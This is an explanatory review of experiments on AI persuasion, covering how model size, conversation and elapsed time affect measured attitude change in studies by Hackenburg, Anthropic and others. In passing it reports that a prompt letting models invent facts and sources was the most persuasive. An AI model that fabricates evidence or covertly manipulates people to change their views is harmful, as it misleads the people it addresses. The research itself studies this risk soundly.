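# Diminishing returns to model size in AI persuasion, and the prospect of superhuman persuasion

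## What persuasiveness means and how it is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and can then write text of their own. Over the past few years researchers have run experiments, many of them on political questions, to find out how far such writing changes people's minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this work, defines persuasion as any intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. This definition includes both good arguments and tricks. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) separates rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. The standard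 measurements do not distinguish between them, so a person who moves six points adds the same amount to the average whether sound evidence or a covert appeal caused the change.

Two of the best-known findings seem to conflict. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested short political messages from 24 models on Americans and found that the largest models' messages were barely more persuasive than those from models a tenth of their size. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters in live text conversations.

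Both findings can be true because the experiments made different comparisons. The earlier one measured how much more persuasive a 200-word text became when a larger model wrote it, and readers could not reply. The later one compared finished AI systems with people in conversations where the AI could respond immediately and at length.

### The persuasive effect

For nearly all of these findings, researchers randomly assign people either to meet the persuader or to a control group. They ask both groups how much they agree, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a stated position, such as that the US should abolish the electoral college. They usually average the answers to three or four similar questions. The persuasive effect is the average agreement in the first group minus that in the control group, in percentage points (pp).

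For example, if the control group averages 50 and the group that read a message averages 56, the estimated effect of the message is 6 percentage points (pp). Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, the two averages would have been about the same without the message.

The precision of an estimate depends on the number of participants. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around that 6 pp runs from roughly 0 to 12, which is too wide to be of much use. With 2,000 in each group, it narrows to about 4 to 8. Distinguishing two models whose effects differ by a single point takes even more people, which is why the single-message experiment had 25,982 participants. Many experimenters also ask for people's opinions beforehand and adjust for them, because most of the spread in final answers comes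 from differences in initial opinions.

A 6 pp effect means that people moved an average of 6 points on the agreement scale. The most common misreading is that 6% of people changed sides. The average doesn't show who moved. It would be the same if everyone shifted by 6 points, if one person in ten shifted by 60 and nobody else moved, or if, in a group of 100, twenty people went up by 40, ten went down by 20 and the rest stayed the same.

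Even if everyone moves by exactly 6 points, the number who cross the midpoint from opposition to support depends on where they started. If half the group would have answered 30 and the other half 70, they end at 36 and 76, and no one changes sides. If half would have answered 47 and the other half 53, they end at 53 and 59, and half the group moves from opposing to supporting. In both cases the control average is 50 and the effect is 6 pp.

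Real data show the same gap between the two measures. In the contest with expert humans, the AI systems' average effect was about 14 percentage points across the first two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of initial opponents ended up on the AI's side, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The 48% covers only the initial opponents, and it includes anyone who would have switched sides after a chat about something else.

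Relative percentages also cause confusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in conversation with British adults and described one instruction to the models as 27% more persuasive than a basic one. The effect rose from 8.34 to 10.60 percentage points, an increase of 2.26 points. Both descriptions are correct, but the relative one sounds much larger.

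### Design choices that change the number

An effect of 10 pp in one experiment and 6 pp in another may reflect different persuaders. It may also reflect different experiments.

The measured size of a persuasive effect depends partly on what the control group does. In the single-message experiment, the control group read nothing and gave an opinion. In the contest with experts, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Comparing against a neutral chat removes any effect that typing to an attentive partner has by itself, so the remaining difference is closer to the effect of the arguments. The choice of control group matters much less for comparisons between persuaders in the same experiment. If the AI scores 12.9 pp and the debaters 8.3 pp against one control group, the AI leads by 4.6 pp whatever the control average is.

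Studies also differ in what they count as success. Some ask readers how persuasive they found a text, which is only a proxy, because people can admire an argument without changing their opinion. Most of the large experiments measure stated attitudes, and a few measure behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant in one study a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI's effect was 21.3 pp, but these were percentage points of the bonus, so people gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group did. This figure isn't comparable with the 14 pp effect on attitudes, and it doesn't show that AI shifts money more easily than opinions. The team also cites its own earlier work, in which effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour did not go together, so neither can be used as a substitute for the other.

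Timing changes the measured effect more than anything else on this list. Most headline figures come from questions asked minutes after the persuasion ends. In the British conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. The follow-up to the contest with experts came after five to ten months. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. The two experiments used different models and issues, so their results can't be combined to show how persuasion fades over time, but they do show that a reported effect is incomplete without the time at which it was measured.

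Finally, the measured effect depends on how many participants already agree, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most five points. In the British experiments, the average effect was 9.4 pp across all participants and 15.2 pp among those who initially disagreed. Starting attitudes also affect comparisons between persuaders. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 pp among people who started fairly low on the scale (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 pp among those who started fairly high (the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that part of this gap arises because people who start higher have less room to move.

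When answers bunch at the top of a scale, experimenters call it a "ceiling effect". They try to limit it by choosing issues on which opinion starts out moderate. The term can mislead here, because the ceiling is a limit of the questionnaire and not evidence of a limit on what a persuader can do.

### Size, compute and post-training

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the values set during training. The models in the single-message experiment ranged from 70 million parameters to more than 300 billion. The top figure is an assumption, because the developers of the two largest models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had not published their sizes.

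Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training, and it grows with the amount of training text as well as with size. For nearly all the open models in the British experiments, the listed compute follows a simple product:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. Qwen1.5-14B has almost twice as many parameters but was trained on only 4 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.4 × 10²³. Training the smaller model therefore took more than twice as much compute, so ranking the two by size gives the opposite order from ranking them by compute.

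After this first phase, a model can continue a text but is unreliable at following instructions. Post-training is the further training that shapes how it answers. It is the main thing that can distort a comparison of model sizes, because a company's largest model has usually also had the most elaborate post-training. To control for this, the researchers in the single-message experiment took 22 open models that had been through only the first phase and trained each on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. Differences in persuasiveness among those models can reasonably be attributed to size. The researchers could not apply the same control to the two commercial models.

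### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Both teams describe the relation between scale and persuasion with a logarithm. In the British experiments it takes the form

effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate *b* at 1.59 pp, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Ten times the compute adds 1.59 pp, a hundred times adds about 3.2 pp, and a thousand times about 4.8 pp.

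The slope in the single-message experiment is 2.9 pp for each tenfold increase. The reported figure of 1.26 pp looks smaller because it uses the natural logarithm, in which one unit is about a 2.7-fold increase. The two slopes are still not comparable, because one is based on parameters and the other on compute.

"Diminishing returns" here means that each added parameter increases persuasiveness by less as models grow. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 9 billion. Going from 100 billion to 1 trillion adds 900 billion but produces the same gain, so the average gain per added parameter is one-hundredth as large.

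The marginal return has not fallen to zero, though, and on a logarithmic curve it never does, so a large enough model would pass any level of persuasion. The curve has to break down somewhere, because with a control average of 50 no effect can exceed 50 pp. But at 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, getting from 10 pp to 50 pp would take about 25 such increases, so the end of the scale is not a practical obstacle.

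A ceiling, by contrast, means that the curve flattens towards some level and stays below it. The data from single messages do not settle whether there is one. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the logarithm with several other curves, including a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. The S-shaped curve fitted somewhat better. When they left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the S-shaped curve and 1.47 for the logarithm, a small difference.

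The S-curve and the logarithmic curve describe the existing models about equally well, but their predictions differ greatly outside the tested range. For a model of 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed size of the largest in the sample, the S-curve implies a gain of 1.25 percentage points and the logarithmic curve implies 5.8, more than four times as much.

The wording in this literature has blurred the distinction. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same experiment, described both a logarithmic law and an "imminent ceiling", although a logarithm has no ceiling. The case for a ceiling rested partly on a separate finding about why larger models did better. The published version says more carefully that returns to size "may soon reach an effective ceiling" in this setting.

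The supposed limit is on how much persuasiveness a developer gains by enlarging a model that was not trained to persuade. The preprint estimates this limit at roughly 12 percentage points for single messages and states that models trained for persuasion might exceed it. A curve of persuasiveness against model size is poor evidence on the separate question of whether there is a limit to how far an audience can be persuaded.

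### True conclusions and accurate claims

Asking whether an AI told the truth can mean asking whether its conclusion is true or whether the claims it used as support are true. For example, someone could argue correctly that vaccines do not cause autism but cite a study that never took place. Someone could also argue that the Moon landings were staged because no stars are visible in the famous photographs, which is an accurate enough claim about the photographs but leads to a false conclusion.

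Large persuasion experiments mostly check whether individual claims are accurate. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used one language model to pick out 466,769 checkable statements from the conversations and another, with web search, to score each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. 81% of the claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the second model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so the method seems sound for checking individual claims, but it does not detect omissions. An advocate can score 100 on every claim and still mislead the listener by leaving out inconvenient facts.

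Such scores also couldn't show whether the AI was arguing for the right side, because nearly all the positions in these experiments concerned policy questions with no answer key, such as whether a country should spend more on something. To test whether truth itself makes an argument more persuasive, researchers need questions with known answers. Jones and Bergen warn that in practice it is hard to establish that a claim is false, because the accepted status of many claims has changed or is still disputed, so such experiments tend to use fairly clear-cut cases.

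When the correct answers are known, we can define the truth advantage as how much more persuasive it is to argue for a true conclusion than for a false one, with the persuader's skill held equal. If a model moves one group 12 pp towards a true statement and a comparable group 9 pp towards a false one, the truth advantage is 3 pp.

The limits of the scale can badly distort this figure. If people already rate a true statement at 80 out of 100, an advocate can raise the rating by at most 20 points, while an opponent can lower it by up to 80. The opponent might then produce the bigger shift with worse arguments. Using statements that people are initially unsure about avoids most of this distortion.

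It is harder to ensure that a model argues the true and false sides with equal skill. Developers often use post-training to discourage models from asserting falsehoods. If a model argues the false side weakly or includes a correction, the results will show a truth advantage even if the audience cannot tell true from false.

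## Single messages and model size

Most of the direct evidence on model size comes from the single-message experiment, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran online from 9 April to 17 May 2024.

### The experiment

The researchers used ten positions on US policy, including abolishing the electoral college, privatizing more of veterans' healthcare and requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). They took all ten from an earlier experiment, which had shown that messages could change opinion on these issues and that neither Democrats nor Republicans were so one-sided that their opinions had no room to shift.

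Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of the ten positions, following three slightly different instructions, for a total of 720. The researchers added one human-written message for each position that had worked well in the earlier experiment. Of the 25,982 participants, 75% read an AI message, 5% read a human one and 20% read no message.

The 22 open models came from five families. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, mostly with the same design and similar training text, so comparing sizes within a family removes many other differences. The researchers also gave every model the same post-training, which removed another difference. The choice of post-training data seems to have mattered little. In a pilot with 2,325 people, the researchers trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on three different public datasets and compared the results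 with Meta's own instruction-following version. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. On this task, post-training on 10,000 public examples worked about as well as Meta's own post-training.

The researchers sorted the models into four groups by size and gave each group the same share of readers. There were 14 models in the group of smallest models and only two in the group of largest models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were the "frontier" (most capable) models in the sample. Each of the smallest models had about 350 readers and each frontier model had about 2,400, so the estimates for individual small models are much less certain.

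### The fitted line

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a plan for their main analysis. It called for a straight line relating the persuasive effect to the natural logarithm of model size:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln N − c)

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is the average model size in the sample, on the same logarithmic scale. A model of average size had an estimated effect of 5.77 percentage points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48). Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size was associated with another 1.26 percentage points (0.65 to 1.87).

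A tenfold increase in model size adds 2.9 pp (1.26 × ln 10), with an interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.3 pp. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 pp (1.26 × ln 2).

The formula doesn't give a definite effect for a model of a given size, because the published description leaves the height of the line unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues give the average size as 37.9 billion parameters, which looks like the ordinary average of the parameter counts, raised a lot by the two largest models. If they centred the logarithm of size, as they say, then 5.77 pp is the effect for a model whose log size is average, which is 18 billion parameters or fewer, judging by the size groups. Switching between these two centres changes the predicted effect at every size by at least 0.9 pp. It doesn't change the differences between sizes, so the 2.9 pp is unaffected.

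The researchers also compared individual models directly. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were about as persuasive as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Several other small models came close.

That result doesn't quite fit the line, on which going from 7 billion to 300 billion parameters should add 1.26 × ln(300/7), or about 4.7 pp. Either Qwen1.5-7B was unusually persuasive for its size, or its score was high by chance. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the models are equally persuasive. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison between 350 readers and 2,400 has a margin of error of about ±3.4 pp, so a real gap of three points could easily go undetected. The direct comparisons show that a good small model can be nearly as persuasive as a frontier model, but the slope across all 24 models is evidence that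 size still matters.

None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the effects in this experiment as 9 percentage points for AI and 8 for humans. Since the average-sized model had an effect of only 5.77 points, the 9-point figure presumably describes the strongest models.

The results also varied widely by issue. The average effect was small on affirmative action, where extra size added little, and much larger on veterans' healthcare, where size helped more. Across the ten issues, the slope had a mean of 1.26 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.87. A tenfold increase in size would therefore add about 0.9 pp on an issue whose slope was one standard deviation below the mean, and about 4.9 pp on an issue one standard deviation above it.

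Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the preprint that this contrast may be less meaningful than it looks. If doubling a model's size adds 1 pp on an issue where messages are very effective and 0.5 pp on one where they are half as effective, the proportional gain is the same. Ten issues are too few to tell whether size really matters more on some topics or whether some topics magnify every difference between persuaders. Either way, a campaign working on a single issue can't assume the average slope applies to it.

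### Forecasts for larger models

According to a summary by Bocconi University in Milan, where one of the researchers worked, going from today's 300-billion-parameter models to 3 trillion or more might add less than 1 percentage point. On the preregistered line, this tenfold increase adds 2.9 percentage points.

Both figures come from the published paper, but from different curves. The smaller one comes from the S-shaped curve in the exploratory analysis. Bocconi accurately calls this the "best-fitting" curve, but its summary doesn't mention that the planned analysis implies a gain about three times as large. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a power law, another curve with diminishing returns, would put much larger models ahead by as much as 5 percentage points.

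The forecast therefore depends heavily on how good the evidence for the S-curve is. AIC and BIC, two standard scores for comparing curves, both reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters, but BIC's penalty is larger. The S-curve beats the logarithmic line by 9.4 points on AIC, which many statisticians would call a clear lead, and by 1.5 on BIC, which is nearly a tie.

There are reasons to trust even the AIC lead less than usual. The researchers compared the curves using a simpler method than in their main analysis, treating every reader's answer as a separate piece of evidence. Readers of the same message share its strengths and weaknesses, so this probably makes the lead look firmer than it is. In the main analysis, the researchers also checked whether the line bends by adding squared and cubed terms for the logarithm of size, but neither significantly improved the prediction. This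 check should have detected a sharp levelling off in persuasiveness, though with 24 models it could have missed a gentle one.

The top of the curve also depends on only four models with more than 40 billion parameters. Two of those were the commercial models, whose sizes were assumed and whose post-training didn't match that of the others. Unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at around 1.7 trillion parameters, not the assumed 300 billion. When the researchers used the larger number for both commercial models, the S-curve's advantage in fit grew, because the same persuasiveness was now attributed to much larger models.

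But the larger number also changes what the forecast means. If the biggest models in the sample already had 1.7 trillion parameters, then 3 trillion is less than a doubling, and a gain under 1 pp is roughly what the logarithmic line implies (1.26 × ln(3/1.7) is about 0.7). Bocconi's summary states a cautious assumption as fact when it refers to "300-billion-parameter giants", and the forecast is hard to interpret without knowing whether that assumption is right.

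Developers might also have trained the two commercial models to be less persuasive, in which case the true returns to size would be higher. Hackenburg and colleagues think this unlikely, because both models wrote political arguments without refusing and because training a model to argue badly would probably harm its writing in general. Their reasoning is plausible, but they had no way to test it.

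### Why larger models did better

To investigate why larger models wrote more persuasive messages, the researchers measured six features of the messages: length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, proportion of moral language, proportion of emotional language, and task completion. They scored task completion from 0 to 3, giving a message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side.

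Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgments. GPT-4 agreed with the final human scores 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the full set. Its agreement with the human scores was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the correct side.

The researchers then used the six features to predict how persuasive each model was, and only task completion was a statistically significant predictor. The relationship was highly nonlinear. Models that averaged 2 or less on task completion had no estimated persuasive effect, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. This makes sense, since a message that is garbled or argues for the wrong side is unlikely to move people in the intended direction.

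Larger models scored higher on task completion, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores. When the researchers added task completion to the main analysis alongside size, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer significant, while task completion remained a significant predictor.

This suggests that larger models are more persuasive only because they go off topic or write nonsense less often than small ones. If so, making models even larger can't add much, because the best models never do either.

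### Whether a plateau follows

The explanation may well be right about the smallest models, but it is much weaker as a forecast for the largest ones, partly for reasons the researchers give themselves. They hadn't preregistered the analysis, and they couldn't randomly assign either model size or task completion. They describe task completion as a possible "mediator", meaning a step through which size affects persuasion, but warn that they did not design the study to identify one.

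If larger models also know more about policy, and this knowledge makes their messages more convincing, then knowledge and task completion would rise together with model size. Adjusting for task completion would then remove much of the apparent effect of knowledge too, even if knowledge were the main reason larger models were more persuasive. An effect that is "no longer significant" also isn't necessarily zero. With 24 models, and with size and task completion so closely related, their separate effects can't be estimated very precisely. A cleaner test would compare large and small models using only messages that scored 3 out of 3.

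Even if task completion explains every past gain, future gains won't necessarily be small. A score of 3, the maximum, means only that a message is readable, on topic and argues for the side it was assigned, so a dull leaflet and a brilliant speech would both get full marks. A model that already scores 3 could therefore still become more persuasive.

The other features didn't measure the quality of the evidence or reasoning either. Length, vocabulary and emotional tone are easy to measure, but they didn't predict persuasiveness in this sample. Nobody scored the messages on how well they anticipated objections or chose the most relevant fact, so the sample can't show what happens when a model gets better at those things.

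It is also hard to argue that single 200-word messages had reached their limit, because some were much more persuasive than others. After accounting for the model and the issue, their persuasive effects had a standard deviation of 3.42 pp. If that spread follows a bell curve, the best of three messages would on average be about 2.9 pp more persuasive than a typical one, the same gain as from a tenfold increase in model size. To get this gain, someone would have to know in advance which message was best, and the gain would be smaller for a good model, since part of the spread must come from small models' failed messages.

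The models also had no training for persuasion and no information about the reader. This was a sensible choice for Hackenburg and colleagues, who wanted results that apply to ordinary general-purpose models, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about what a developer who wanted persuasive messages could achieve. One indication comes from *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), in which a model trained on persuasive examples changed participants' attitudes more than a model trained only on conspiracy material.

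The experiment indicates that in 2024, making a general-purpose model bigger was an expensive way to get a slightly more persuasive 200-word text. A small open model could already write one about as effective as a human researcher's. This is mixed news for anyone worried about mass-produced propaganda, because the largest models added little persuasive power, but propagandists don't need them.

### Anthropic's comparison of Claude generations

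Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* on 9 April 2024, the day that experiment began. The paper reported that larger and more capable models were more persuasive, and for a while it was the main evidence for such a trend.

Anthropic compared five of its own models, two from a smaller, cheaper class (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and three from the most capable class (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). The researchers wrote 56 claims on 28 topics where they expected few people to have firm views, such as how to regulate AI companions or what ethical rules should govern space exploration. The models and paid volunteers wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim. The volunteers were not experts, but the most persuasive of them earned a bonus.

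The study's 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument, and then rated their support again. Anthropic used the change in rating to measure the argument's persuasiveness. Within each class of model, every new generation scored higher than the one before. Claude 3 Opus scored highest among the models. Human-written arguments scored slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

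These scores don't translate into persuasive effects as defined here. One point on a scale from 1 to 7 covers about 17% of its range, but converting the units isn't enough, because Anthropic measured each person's change from before to after with no comparable group that read nothing about the same claim. Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have raised their second rating because they felt the study expected it.

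Anthropic included a different kind of control. It showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their views. That rules out careless or random answering as a major cause of the results. It is weaker evidence against a wish to be cooperative, because someone might politely give ground on space ethics but not on the freezing point of water.

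The study also doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Anthropic could have changed the training text, the post-training and much else between Claude 1.3 and Claude 3 Opus, and it doesn't give the models' sizes. Newer generations were more persuasive, but the study can't show how much of the increase came from extra parameters. With only two models in one class and three in the other, it also can't show whether the gains were slowing down.

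The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found that better models wrote more persuasive messages and that Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as human writers. The larger experiment could also estimate how much size contributed, because it included 22 models of known size with matching post-training.

Anthropic's study also had each model write from four different prompts. The prompt that allowed models to invent facts and sources was the most persuasive on average. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than emotional and rhetorical language. These differences arose without any change in model size.

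### Tests of newer models

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) notes that the 24-model experiment included no newer models, and that it is unclear whether recent gains in general ability have made models more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also used single messages in the British experiments, as a baseline for conversation. Nobody appears to have repeated the controlled comparison of model sizes using single messages from models released in 2025 or 2026.

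The best recent evidence on single texts comes from a study of a slightly different question, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version of each paragraph from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI version but did so in only 23% of cases.

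In June 2026, the researchers showed a selection of both kinds of paragraph to 7,996 new readers, who rated their agreement before and after reading. The AI versions moved opinion 1.41 points further than the human ones on the 0–100 scale. This advantage is modest, and the comparison was an easy one, because the human paragraphs came from ordinary people who were explaining their views rather than competing to persuade.

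The average covers two kinds of pairs that the researchers had chosen. In some, the AI changed readers' impressions of the writer very little, and in others it changed them a lot, for instance by making the writer seem more confident or better informed. The AI version had no significant advantage in persuasion in the first kind and a 2.87-point advantage in the second.

Most of these human paragraphs were presumably readable, on topic and on the side their writers believed in, so they would have scored well on task completion. If the AI versions were still more persuasive, something beyond basic competence must explain the difference, which bears on the supposed plateau. In an earlier part of the study, readers had rated AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and their writers 7.8 points more confident, so either quality could be responsible.

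The evidence is only suggestive, though. Röttger and colleagues did not randomly assign how much the AI changed a paragraph. AI also changed impressions most when the human writing was weakest, so some of the 2.87 points may reflect poor originals more than skilled rewriting. The study did not compare models by size, so it can't show whether a larger model would have widened the gap.

Pooling studies doesn't settle the matter either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined comparisons between AI and human persuaders and found an overall difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. The type of model did not significantly explain why some studies favoured AI and others favoured humans. But the studies were few and differed in format and in how they measured success, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference between models.

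Some researchers have avoided the cost of recruiting thousands of people by using a second AI model as the audience. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models were more persuasive in a single round. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared four sizes of Qwen model and found diminishing returns to the persuader's size, while the size of the listening model mattered far more. The second pattern resembles the human results, but both studies are weak support for them, because AI judgments of persuasiveness may not match people's. When Anthropic had models judge how persuasive its arguments were, their scores matched human judgments poorly. The company suspected that the models were biased towards their own arguments or too prone to agree.

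## What conversation adds to a single message

In a conversation, an AI can respond to a person's actual objections, which the writer of a fixed message never hears, and it has much more time to make its case. The best evidence on how much this adds comes from the British conversation experiments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes three of them.

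### The British experiments

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They included 42,357 different people. The figure usually given, 76,977 participants, counts some people more than once.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one political position. For the first round of conversations, they took ten positions from YouGov polls, looking for moderate initial support and a balance of left and right. They used another 697 in later rounds, for a total of 707.

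Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the position and explained their view in writing. Most then discussed the position by text with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversation had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten. Participants received the same pay regardless of its length, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same three statements again.

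Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people left after random assignment without giving a final opinion, and there were signs that some groups lost more people than others. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses assuming that none of these people had changed their minds. The main results barely changed.

### A conversation against a 200-word message

In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the messages in the first experiment, and GPT-4.5, a later and probably much larger OpenAI model, wrote them in the third. This let the researchers compare each model's messages with its own conversations.

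Conversation won both times. GPT-4o's lead was 2.94 pp (95% interval 1.45 to 4.43) and GPT-4.5's was 3.60 pp (2.55 to 4.65).

Hackenburg and colleagues also express these leads as percentages, 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Dividing each lead by its percentage gives a single-message effect of 7.2 pp for GPT-4o (2.94 ÷ 0.41) and 6.9 pp for GPT-4.5 (3.60 ÷ 0.52). The article gives the same effect for GPT-4.5 but 6.1 pp for GPT-4o, which would make GPT-4o's lead 48%. The 41% is therefore either a slip or uses a baseline that the article doesn't explain.

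There is no good evidence that the larger model wrote a stronger message. GPT-4.5 was trained with an estimated five or six times as much compute as GPT-4o. Its message scored either 0.3 points lower or 0.8 points higher than GPT-4o's, depending on which figure is right, and the margin of error on GPT-4o's message alone is 1.1 points. The two messages also came from different experiments with different sets of issues, so even a bigger gap would have been hard to interpret.

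The experiments don't show that conversation's three-point lead came from the AI's ability to adapt to what people said. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, while a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. People in conversation saw more arguments, spent longer thinking about the issue and put their own views into words, any of which could have moved them further.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people a fixed text as long as a typical conversation, or by showing them the transcript of someone else's conversation, which has the same arguments but no replies to the reader. The British experiments did neither, so they measure the gain from replacing a short message with a long chat. That is still useful because a campaign that used a chatbot would be making the same replacement.

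### One month later

Participants in the first experiment gave their opinions again after a month. By then, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, which the researchers describe as durable attitude change. The supplementary tables also give the result for the single message, which changes the interpretation of that figure.

| GPT-4o's persuasion | Straight afterwards | One month later | Share remaining |
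|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word message, first round | 6.05 pp | 3.00 pp | 50% |
| Conversation, first round | 8.80 pp | 3.17 pp | 36% |
| Conversation, second round | 8.99 pp | 3.75 pp | 42% |

Talking with GPT-4o for several minutes initially moved people nearly three points further from the control group than reading a short text did. A month later, that difference had shrunk to about 0.2 points.

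This shrinkage is unlikely to be due to chance. In the researchers' own test, the effect of conversation fell by 2.84 pp more than the effect of the message, with an interval from 0.47 to 5.21. The size of the remaining lead is less certain. The margin of error at one month is between one and two points, so conversation could still have been ahead by a point. These figures include only people who answered both times, and there is no such follow-up for GPT-4.5.

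The effect of conversation may fade faster because people slightly overstate their agreement out of politeness to a partner who has just spent nine minutes being attentive and reasonable, and that politeness would wear off quickly. People may also forget most of the facts from a long conversation, while the two or three points in a short message are easier to remember. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an estimate that conversation is 40 or 50% more persuasive than a message applies only to the first few minutes afterwards.

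The comparison also assumes that people will have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many people would voluntarily keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

As a rough calculation, suppose everyone in a group would read the message but only some would agree to talk, and those who refuse don't change their minds. Based on the immediate effects, the conversation shifts the group's average more than the message does only if more than 69% of people agree to it (6.05 ÷ 8.80). Based on the effects after a month, about 95% would have to agree. Real campaigns can't get everyone to read a message either, but reading for a minute takes much less time and effort than a nine-minute debate.

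### Studies that found no gain from interaction

Several smaller studies have found that conversation adds little or nothing. Noels and colleagues, in their survey, describe the direct comparisons as mixed.

Hackenburg and colleagues single out *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) as contrasting sharply with their own study. In May 2024, Argyle's team ran two experiments with Americans, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial position.

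The experiment compared four ways of arguing. One group read a generic message, and a second read a message written for them personally. A third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly. The fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer encourages people to find their own reasons for changing. The researchers had predicted that each method would be more effective than the one before it.

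All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither kind of conversation clearly beat the generic message. Argyle and colleagues say their design could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more.

This result and the British one, where the leads were 2.94 and 3.60 points, could both be correct. They conflict only if conversation adds a fixed number of points. If it instead increases the effect of any argument by about half, it adds only 1.5 points to a 3-point message, which is too small for the American experiments to detect reliably.

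The content of the arguments may matter too. Argyle and colleagues checked that GPT-4 made similar arguments in all four conditions, to isolate the psychological effect of taking part. The British researchers put no such limit on their models, which could bring in new facts at every turn. If conversation works mainly by delivering more material, a study that keeps the material similar should find little gain.

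A trial on cancer screening, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), had results similar to the American study's, but its estimates are less precise, with a little over 200 people in each group. Compared with no message, a single AI message raised people's stated intention to have a colonoscopy by 5.48 points, and a chatbot raised it by 4.23. For a stool test, the message raised intention by 11.87 points and the chatbot by 12.90.

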